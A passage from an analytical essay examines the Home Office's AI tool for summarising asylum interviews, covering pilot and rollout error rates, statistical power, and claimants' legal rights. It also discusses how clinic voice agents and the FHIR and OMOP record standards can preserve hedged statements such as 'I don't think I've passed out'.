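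The model writes prose instead of filling in fields, but it can still omit facts and strengthen claims. The main difference from the clinic is that an official can open the transcript, whereas the booking software receives only the record.

Small and doubtful details matter in asylum law. An official first decides, on the balance of probabilities, whether the claimant has a characteristic, such as a religion or political opinion, that would cause them to fear persecution, and whether they do fear it. The official then decides whether persecution is reasonably likely if they return. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group, quotes a judgment under which "everything capable of having a bearing has to be given the weight" it deserves. The official therefore has a duty to consider even a tentative remark that proves nothing,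 and a summary that omits the remark removes that evidence.

Making a statement sound more certain can also hurt a claimant. In an invented example, a woman says "I think the men came in March", and the summary reads "The men came in March." She had said April in an earlier interview. An official who saw only the summary might think she had contradicted herself and doubt the rest of her account, when the words "I think" would probably have led the official to put the difference down to an uncertain memory.

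### The pilot

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week trials in 2024, in two offices that were available to take part. In May and June, 60 officials used the tool and 15 worked without it. In September and October, 45 used it and 15 did not. The officials logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

Officials with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. The officials reported their own times, and the evaluation doesn't mention assigning them to the groups at random, so some of the gap could come from differences between the groups in officials or cases.

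Technical specialists checked each summary against their own standard of accuracy before any official saw it. They removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. The pilot's other results therefore apply only to summaries that passed this check.

Only 26 officials answered the survey after the first trial, and the Home Office discarded the second survey because just six replied. Of the 26, 77% felt the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% felt it gave them the right amount of information. Six of them (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) cites a news report that half of the officials who tested the tool said it had given them incorrect information, but that figure doesn't appear in the published evaluation.

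The summaries also had no references to the transcript. An official who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript, sometimes 50 pages or more, for the passage behind it, and some officials said they saved little time for this reason. The designers had left references out of the pilot to keep the tool simple.

### What such a small study could have detected

Assessors used the Home Office's quality-assurance system to review a sample of decisions from both groups and see whether the tool had affected them. They upheld a similar share in each group and did not link any of the failed decisions to the tool. The Home Office concluded that the tool had made decisions neither better nor worse.

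The evaluation gives neither the number of decisions reviewed nor the shares upheld, but it is possible to work out what a study of this size could have found. The smallest true difference that it would detect 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

d ≈ 2.8 × √(p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where p is the share of decisions that assessors uphold and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers reviewed in the two groups. The table gives the result for the best case, in which they reviewed every logged decision, and for an invented sample of 50 from each group.

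| Decisions reviewed | If assessors uphold 50% | If assessors uphold 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 334 with the tool, 95 without | 16 points | 10 points |
| 50 with the tool, 50 without | 28 points | 17 points |

Even in the best case, the tool could have spoiled one decision in twenty and the study would probably not have detected it. Detecting a fall from 50% to 45% would take about 1,560 decisions in each group. The pilot is good evidence against a disaster, at least when summaries are screened, but it provides almost no evidence about occasional serious errors.

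An assessor can link a bad decision to the tool only by comparing the summary with the transcript and noticing an omission, a weakness that more cases would also not fix. In their opinion for Open Rights Group, the lawyers argue that the Home Office should have measured directly whether the summaries identified the facts that mattered to each claim. This would also need far fewer cases, because assessors could check many facts in each summary without waiting for one to change a decision.

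The pilot was also too small to compare most groups of claimants. Outcomes didn't differ significantly for the most common nationality, but the Home Office acknowledges that it couldn't fully test other characteristics.

### The rollout

A week before the tool went into operation, the responsible minister, Alex Norris, was still citing the pilot's 9% as its error rate. An MP then asked how the Home Office would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching officials. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, Norris (2026) replied that officials must read all the evidence, that quality checks cover whether they have considered every document submitted, and that the department was setting up ways to evaluate the tool and collect feedback. He described no check on each summary before use. The specialists' screening, which kept the worst summaries from officials during the pilot, seems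 to have ended when the pilot did.

Specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July, according to *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), which draws on documents including the freedom of information response FOI2026/10371. Of the summaries, 139 passed, 45 (22%) failed, and 19 had neither result. Summaries that fail or that a specialist flags go to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed.

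If the sample was random, the failure rate for all summaries is probably between about 17% and 28%. Counting only the 30 that failed the second review gives a rate of 15%, with a range of about 11% to 20%. Both ranges would be wrong if specialists had picked summaries that looked suspicious or were quick to check. Open Rights Group calls the exercise "dip sampling", but that term doesn't specify how the specialists chose the summaries.

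The organisation also complains that specialists checked just 0.3% of summaries, but the true share is probably higher. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, the figure compares the 203 checked summaries with an estimated 70,000 cases processed in four months. A case is not necessarily an interview, and the tool started only on 27 April. The estimate also exceeds the whole backlog of cases awaiting a first decision, which was 62,171 at the end of September 2025. The small share is a problem for the claimants whose summaries nobody checked. It has little effect on the precision of the estimated error rate, because 203 randomly chosen summaries would give nearly the same range for 10,000 summaries as for 70,000.

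The marking rule is more worrying than the sample size. Specialists score each summary on five criteria, but a summary fails only if they judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for factual consistency. Another criterion, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts. As Illingworth points out, a low relevance score can't make a summary fail.

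This means the test can fail a summary for being unfaithful but not directly for being incomplete. A specialist who noticed that a summary left out an arrest, for example, could still call it useless for orientation. But a summary that correctly gives the claimant's nationality, religion and route to Britain may well be useful for orientation without the arrest. The 22% may therefore not include many omissions, and publishing the relevance scores would show how many.

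The new error rate and the pilot's 9% measure different things, so they can't show whether the tool got worse, though Open Rights Group emphasises that the new rate is higher. The pilot's specialists removed summaries for missing information, which the new rule doesn't directly penalise, while the new rule can fail an accurate summary for not being useful. Even so, neither of the new figures seems reassuring.

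### Do officials still read everything?

The government's defence is that officials must read all the evidence before they decide, so even a bad summary should do little harm. In the pilot's 11 interviews, nobody felt that the summary had influenced their decision or could do so. Users described it as a reminder of what a claim was about, and an official who can more easily keep track of a 50-page transcript may reach a better decision. The opinion's lawyers agree with the government on the central point of law, writing that "no issue would arise" if an official properly considers all the source material.

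Critics doubt that this happens. Ministers cite a saving of 23 minutes in reviewing transcripts, and Illingworth argues that officials save this time only to the extent that they read the summary instead of the transcript. The lawyers also find it hard to see how the tool could save time if officials had to read everything to check a summary.

This argument is strong but not conclusive. People can read a long document faster when they already know what it is about. An official might also read the whole transcript once, then use the summary instead of rereading it before writing the decision. The pilot logged total minutes, which can't show whether officials saved time in these ways or by skimming. The lawyers recommend an audit trail that records each step of a decision, which could settle the question if it included how long the official had the transcript open.

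Officials may also follow the rules and still miss an error. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing for Parliament, object that nobody requires officials to check a summary against the transcript. Norris says they must read the transcript. Both statements can be true, because officials can read the transcript without comparing it with the summary.

Figures for the whole system don't yet show a benefit. According to Open Rights Group's analysis, reported by the Electronic Immigration Network, the monthly number of first decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision was 29% longer. Staffing, policy or the mix of cases could explain these changes, so they don't show that the tool slowed decisions. The longer wait makes the summary more important, because an official who remembers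 less of an interview relies more on what they read before deciding.

### Can reviewers notice what is missing?

The interviews are weak evidence that the summaries had no influence. Even taken at face value, unanimous answers from 11 people are compatible with almost a quarter of all users feeling otherwise. More importantly, people can't report how a missing fact affected them if they never knew about it.

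Experiments on this question are scarce, and none seems to have tested asylum officials. The closest is the small trial by Bedi and colleagues, in which three clinicians working without help caught only about half of the omissions. Three people are too few to represent clinicians, let alone asylum officials. But officials might catch even fewer omissions, because the clinicians knew their task was to find errors, while an official has a claim to decide and others waiting. The opinion's lawyers also warn of *automation bias*, a tendency to trust a computer's output too much.

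An omission is harder to spot than a false statement because nothing on the page looks wrong. An official who remembers the interview may notice if a summary gives the claimant the wrong religion, but if it leaves out a neighbour who witnessed an arrest, the official has to remember the neighbour unprompted.

Officials can report bad summaries to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Illingworth rightly cautions that voluntary reporting always misses cases, so this number is weak evidence of the summaries' quality. But it suggests that the inbox can't serve as a safeguard. If officials had received only 5,000 summaries, and 15% were as poor as those that failed the second review, there would have been fewer than one report for every hundred of the 750 bad summaries.

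The Home Office could test its officials with closed cases. It would give each official a full transcript and a summary, remove one important fact from half of the summaries, and count how often the written decision took account of that fact. Suppose 95% of officials use the fact when the summary includes it and 80% when it doesn't. About 75 decisions in each group would usually be enough to detect that difference, far fewer than the 1,560 needed to detect a small change in overall quality. The result would show whether reading the transcript makes up for a poor summary, an assumption on which the government's whole defence depends.

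The Home Office's AI asylum tools may face an outside inspection. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays that the borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's inspection topics. The Home Office has promised to publish updated evaluations.

### The right to see and correct the summary

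Claimants are unusually well placed to notice an omission from the summary because they know what they said in the interview. They can correct the transcript, but they never see the summary, and the Home Office doesn't tell them it exists. It explained in a freedom of information response that the tool is an additional aid and that the official has to review the full transcript anyway.

The lawyers think this secrecy is probably unlawful. In their view, the common law's requirement of a fair procedure entitles claimants to know that the Home Office is using AI on their claim and how, and to receive the summary. They reason that mistakes have grave consequences and that claimants are well placed to correct them. This is advice to a campaigning organisation, not a court ruling, and a court might accept the Home Office's answer that the transcript is the real record.

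The lawyers also rely on data protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to see it and have errors corrected. The law exempts cases where these rights would harm immigration control, but they can't foresee how the exemption could apply here. The law also lets people have incomplete data completed, which matters when a summary leaves out an arrest, because a right to correct false statements wouldn't be enough to restore it. Completion takes into account what the data is for, and that seems to fit a summary meant to tell an official what a claim is about.

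A right to see the summary would have drawbacks. Many claimants would need a translation, and most would need advice, because they may not know which details matter in law. Together these could easily take longer than the 23 minutes the official saves. A frightened person might ask for changes to accurate sentences, though an official can check any proposed correction against the transcript. Disclosure would also let outsiders measure the tool's accuracy, as the lawyers point out.

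A claimant who receives the summary while the official is still weighing the evidence can point out the missing arrest. One who receives it after the decision may have to appeal, and would first have to show that the official relied on the summary instead of the transcript.

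## Designs that keep the qualifiers

An asylum claimant never sees the Home Office's summary, but a clinic's voice agent can check its record with the caller before the call ends. Developers can also redesign the record so that it includes a place to record hedges.

### One row per claim

The clinic's form has one slot per question, so it can't hold both the caller's account of his blackouts and his wife's. A more detailed schema has one row per claim, with fields for the assertion status, the person concerned, the time and the source. A hedged answer like "I don't think I've passed out" then doesn't have to be recorded as a firm "no", and the brother's heart trouble stays separate from the caller's.

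*Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes VerClin, a medical question-answering system built on rows like these. For each claim in a patient's message, a language model records whom it concerns, its assertion status, its time, any measurement and the exact words. An ordinary program then compares the claims with the conditions in health guidelines and gives each condition one of four values: supported, contradicted, both or unknown. "Both" means that the evidence conflicts, and "unknown" means that there isn't enough of it. Many forms would leave a blank in either case. If a guideline requires chest pain and a recent long flight, and the patient mentions only the pain, the program returns "unknown" rather than "no".

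On HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult health conversations, VerClin scored 50.4%. GPT-5.2, the model it runs on, scored 45.7% when it was simply given the five most relevant guidelines. VerClin also did better on a second benchmark and tied on a third. But its guidelines came from the benchmarks' own material, and the researchers had used its failures on the same benchmarks to correct it. The scores also measure the quality of the final answers, not whether the qualifiers survived. Du and colleagues' test supports a certainty field more directly. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the correct certainty level out of five for 78% of findings in short passages.

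The main drawback is that the records get larger. Four questions with four qualifiers each add 16 fields to the clinic's original four. If the model gets 1% of fields wrong, independently, the share of records with at least one error rises from about 4% to 18%, although most of those errors would be in details that the old form didn't include. Anthropic also accepts at most 16 fields per request that allow alternative types, such as text or null. A developer can stay under that limit by listing "not stated" as an ordinary value.

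### Evidence spans

Storing a supporting quotation from the transcript with each entry lets a reviewer compare the entry with what was said without replaying the call. Officials couldn't easily make that comparison with the Home Office's summaries. Storing quotations mainly prevents fabrication, because software can reject any entry whose quotation doesn't appear in the transcript.

Models don't always copy exactly, however. In *What Are the Facts?*, Bendová, Knap and colleagues (2025) had Gemini Flash 2.0 copy out the passage describing the offence from Slovak criminal verdicts. Only 26 of 100 copies were identical to the original, though 97 were at least 95% the same. Their software therefore finds the matching passage in the verdict and stores that instead of the model's version. A similarity score alone could miss a change in meaning. In Slovak, the two-letter prefix "ne-" can negate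 a verb, so a copy of average length (1,257 characters) could lose a denial and still be 99.8% the same.

Restoring the original wording fixes a quotation that is missing a word in the middle, but not one that starts or stops in the wrong place. "I've passed out" appears word for word in the harness caller's first sentence, right after "I don't think". "I went blank" is also word for word, but it omits the mention of his wife at one end and "maybe twice" at the other. A program that only checks whether the words appear in the transcript would accept both.

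Storing whole sentences prevents most such cuts, but even a whole sentence can be too short. A reader who sees only "It only happens when I wear my work harness" can't tell what "it" is. The caller's full statement is only 190 characters long, so the clinic could attach all of it to every row. For longer calls, it could store each quotation's position in the transcript so that readers can check the surrounding words, but keeping the transcript creates a privacy risk. Quotations are also no more accurate than the speech recogniser's output, so Whisper's invented remark about a handicap would pass any check against the transcript.

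### Reading the answer back

An agent that reads a value back to the caller before storing it can catch both misheard and misunderstood words. Polaris, Hippocratic AI's telephone system, does this for names, telephone numbers, email addresses, medicines and dates, and stores only what the caller explicitly confirms. Mukherjee and colleagues write that reading values back "substantially lowers the risk of incorrect records" and adds little time, but they give no separate figures for it.

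Callers rarely hedge about those details. With symptoms, the wording of the read-back matters more. If the agent says "So you haven't passed out", a polite caller may agree, and the record then contains an unqualified denial that he seems to have approved. "You don't think you've passed out, but your wife has seen you go blank, perhaps twice" keeps both accounts and lets him correct the number. Some callers will agree to anything nearly right to finish the call, so a confirmation is weaker evidence than a correction.

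Polaris also checks one-word replies, which are easy to mishear. A second model takes similar-sounding candidates, such as "no" and "now", and picks the one that best fits the conversation, which adds a tenth of a second. The company reports that errors on such replies fell from 2.4% to 0.2%. It gives the same two figures when comparing a commercial recogniser with its own, so the extra check may not account for the whole drop. Choosing the word that fits best may also record the wrong answer when a caller says something unexpected.

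### Follow-up questions

Polaris asks a follow-up question when the recogniser has low confidence, when a medicine or dose is implausible, or when a reply doesn't fit the conversation. It asks about the most likely confusion, such as whether it heard a medicine's name correctly, instead of saying "please repeat that". Errors from misunderstandings were 16.3% with the commercial recogniser and 2.0% with the company's own system, but the two setups differed in more than the follow-up questions.

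All of these triggers detect the software's uncertainty. A clearly audible "maybe twice" wouldn't set off any of them, so the clinic needs another trigger for callers who hedge. That trigger should apply only where the answer could change what the clinic does, as with "I don't think I've passed out".

An open question such as "What did your wife see?" can recover an omitted detail without suggesting an answer. Some doubts will remain, because a man who went blank may not remember the episode. If the agent keeps asking, he may guess, and the guess will look more certain in the record than his original hedge. After one or two attempts, the agent should record that the man is unsure.

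### A second pass over the whole call

Polaris's first pass runs during the call and uses only a small part of the conversation. This makes it less likely to attach an answer to the wrong field, but it can miss a correction that comes ten minutes later. The second pass covers the whole transcript and lists every candidate answer with the words that support it. The final step then chooses one or marks the field as unresolved.

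The final step should choose between conflicting statements when one speaker corrects himself, for example about his date of birth, but not when two people disagree. Picking the caller's account over his wife's would remove her evidence from the record, and entering only "unresolved" would hide who said what. A clinic should keep both claims and use "unresolved" for the question of which is right.

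An unresolved field also creates work, because someone has to call the person back. If both passes drop the same hedge, their answers match, so the software finds no conflict.

Polaris filled 98.5% of fields correctly in its third version and 99.86% in its fourth, but the company changed much else between them, including the speech recogniser. The effect of a different check is easier to isolate. Polaris wrongly told patients that it had booked an appointment in 0.49% of audited scheduling interactions, and in 0.13% once a checker compared its claims with the booking system during the call. No database records what a caller meant by "maybe", so a second pass over a transcript probably can't catch errors as reliably as that checker.

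### The harness caller's record, rebuilt

Suppose that the agent asks the caller whether he has had chest pain on other days, and he answers, "There's been a twinge, maybe." The agent reads everything back with its qualifiers and he agrees. The record could then look like this:

| Claim | Status | Person | Source | Time or condition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed out | Doubtful denial | Caller | Caller | Not stated | "I don't think I've passed out" |
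| Went blank, perhaps twice | Reported | Caller | Wife | Only in work harness | "my wife says I went blank, maybe twice"; "It only happens when I wear my work harness" |
| Chest pain | Denied | Caller | Caller | Today | "No chest pain, well, not today" |
| Chest pain | Possible | Caller | Caller | Other days | "There's been a twinge, maybe" |
| Heart trouble, kind unknown | Present | Brother | Caller | At forty | "My brother had a heart thing at forty" |

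The designs depend on one another. Without the time field, the second pass would find both "denied" and "possible" for chest pain and wrongly mark a conflict. Without the read-back, "only in work harness" would be based on the model's guess that "it" means the blank spells.

### What FHIR and OMOP keep

Hospitals and software companies exchange records in a standard format called FHIR, and many research databases use a standard layout called OMOP. A record may therefore be converted twice more after the clinic stores it, and each conversion could drop a qualifier.

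In FHIR, a condition can carry a *verification status*. HL7, the organisation that publishes the standard, defines four main values:

- *Unconfirmed* means that there isn't enough evidence to treat the condition as confirmed. It has two subtypes, for a tentative diagnosis and for one of several competing diagnoses.
- *Confirmed* means that there is enough evidence.
- *Refuted* means that diagnostic and clinical evidence has ruled the condition out.
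- *Entered in error* means that the statement isn't valid.

These values describe the evidence for a diagnosis, not how sure a speaker sounds. "I don't think I've passed out" and "I think I've passed out" would both have to be recorded as "unconfirmed". Even a caller's flat denial hardly counts as "refuted", because nobody has examined him.

FHIR can hold other qualifiers in *modifier extensions*, additions that change what a record means. HL7's *Understanding FHIR Modifier Extensions* gives the example of a program that reads "No evidence of pneumonia" in a note and produces a pneumonia record with a modifier marking it as negated. Software that ignores the modifier will wrongly show the patient as having pneumonia. The standard therefore forbids software to process data with a modifier it doesn't recognise. The software may instead reject the record, display its text without extracting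 anything, or pass it to a person.

OMOP's conditions table is stricter. According to version 5.4 of the specification from OHDSI, the research network behind OMOP, it should leave out "rule out" and "question of" diagnoses, family history and past diagnoses. Most of these belong in a general table of observations. HL7 also advises recording plain denials as observations. OHDSI concedes that the original data don't always show that a doctor was only ruling something out, so some "rule out" diagnoses end up in the conditions table anyway.

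Leaving out a doubtful condition can amount to recording that the patient didn't have it, because OMOP defines an *observation period* for each patient, during which the absence of a record indicates that an event didn't happen. If the clinic leaves out the caller's possible blackout, a researcher who looks only at the condition table will count him as someone who hasn't had one.

OMOP does have a place for the missing details. *Representing and Utilizing Clinical Textual Data for Real World Studies* (Keloth, Banda and colleagues, 2023) describes a table for facts that software finds in clinical notes. The table can hold the term's position in the note, the time, a list of modifiers and up to 250 characters of surrounding text, which is enough for the harness caller's whole statement.

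The same table has a flag for whether the patient has or had the condition. According to documentation from UCLH, a London hospital trust, the flag is false if the condition is negated, conditional, very uncertain or someone else's. The caller's blank spells, which depend on the harness, and his brother's heart trouble would therefore get the same "false" as a flat denial, and only the list of modifiers would distinguish them.

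In 2023, OHDSI's analysis tools didn't read this table. Researchers could use its contents in the network's studies only through improvised workarounds, according to *Making NLP-derived data actionable within the OHDSI ecosystem* (Gurley, Zollo-Venecek and colleagues, 2023). The paper proposed copying the facts into the main tables, with a link back to the quoted text.

Qualifiers can also disappear in conversion between the two standards. HL7's *StructureMap*, a draft set of rules for converting FHIR conditions to OMOP, copies the clinical status, such as active or resolved, but not the verification status. Without a separate filter, the rules would turn a refuted pneumonia into a diagnosis of pneumonia, an error HL7 warns about elsewhere in the same guide. The rules also give every condition the same code for its origin, whether a doctor recorded it or the patient reported it.

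HL7's *Narrative Conformance Statements* (2026), from a July draft of the guide's next version, would require developers to keep facts reported by patients distinguishable from those reported by clinicians, and to document what the conversion loses. It would also forbid software from silently converting a record when a modifier changes its clinical meaning.

### The ClinicalBench experiment

Few researchers have tested whether storing qualifiers improves later uses of the records. In May 2026, Stinard tested this with 400 questions about the hospital notes of 43 patients. A program stored each fact with one of seven assertion labels and a tag for past, current or future, then selected facts and passages for Claude Opus 4.6 to use in answering the questions.

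| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the patient | 21.8% |
| Passages found by a search for similar meaning | 50.8% |
| Facts and passages, without labels | 50.0% |
| Facts and passages, with assertion labels and time tags | 46.2% |
| The same, chosen by question type (guessed from keywords) | 60.2% |
| The same, chosen by question type (supplied in advance) | 68.5% |

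Adding only the labels and time tags lowered the score slightly, though the drop could be chance (p = 0.26). Accuracy rose by 22.7 percentage points on questions about negation and by 15 on questions about uncertainty, but fell by 30 points on questions about past conditions and by 45 on questions about the order of events. The first two categories gained 31 correct answers, the other two lost 33, and the remaining questions had a net loss of 13. Stinard added the labels and time tags together, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the losses.

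In one of Stinard's examples, a patient had gallstones at one admission but not at the next. The stored fact kept the label "present" from the earlier notes, which seems to have misled the model. When asked about past conditions, it treated the gallstones as current. The program corrected this by choosing evidence according to the type of question. For questions about the past, it picked facts tagged "past" and conditions that appeared in an earlier admission but not in the latest one. For questions about the present, it picked only current facts, and for questions about change, it compared the admissions.

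The 68.5% score depends on someone telling the program what type of question is coming, so 60.2% is the realistic figure. Each type of question also had its own prompt, which may explain part of the gain, and Stinard didn't test the selection without the labels. The earlier comparison with full notes also showed that the automatic scores for two of the nine question types are doubtful.

Two outside physicians rated answers to 50 questions without knowing which system had produced them. Both accepted 24% of the answers that the model gave without patient data and 46% of those from the full system, a difference of 22 points with a 95% interval of 5 to 32. This shows that a model answers better when it knows something about the patient, but not that the labels or the selection helped, because the physicians didn't rate the versions in between. The full system's advantage was 30 points in the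 senior physician's ratings but only 2 in the trainee's.

Stinard designed the benchmark, built the system and generated the first reference answers, and has founded a company that may use the technology. An audit of 120 questions found that 56% of the reference answers were defective, mainly because the labelling program misread a qualifier. It treated "history of heart failure" as a resolved condition, whereas doctors usually use the phrase for a chronic one. The scoring program agreed with a physician on 54% of answers (κ = 0.18). For questions about uncertainty, it looked for keywords without checking whether the answer affirmed or denied the condition, so the 15-point gain on those questions may not be real.

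So many flaws make the sizes of these effects unreliable. It is still plausible that a stored qualifier helps only if the next step uses it, and Gurley and colleagues found the same pattern in OHDSI's tools.

### Changing the booking rule

The clinic's software offers a same-day appointment if the field for loss of consciousness or chest pain contains "yes". The rebuilt record has "doubtful denial" for loss of consciousness, and "denied" and "possible" for chest pain. Because neither field contains "yes", the software offers the harness caller a routine appointment, as it did with the naive record.

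In the earlier example with 1,000 callers, storing the hedge without changing the rule would leave the expected cost at 0.46 per call. Adding one line to the rule, so that a doubtful denial also leads to a same-day visit, would lower it to 0.36.
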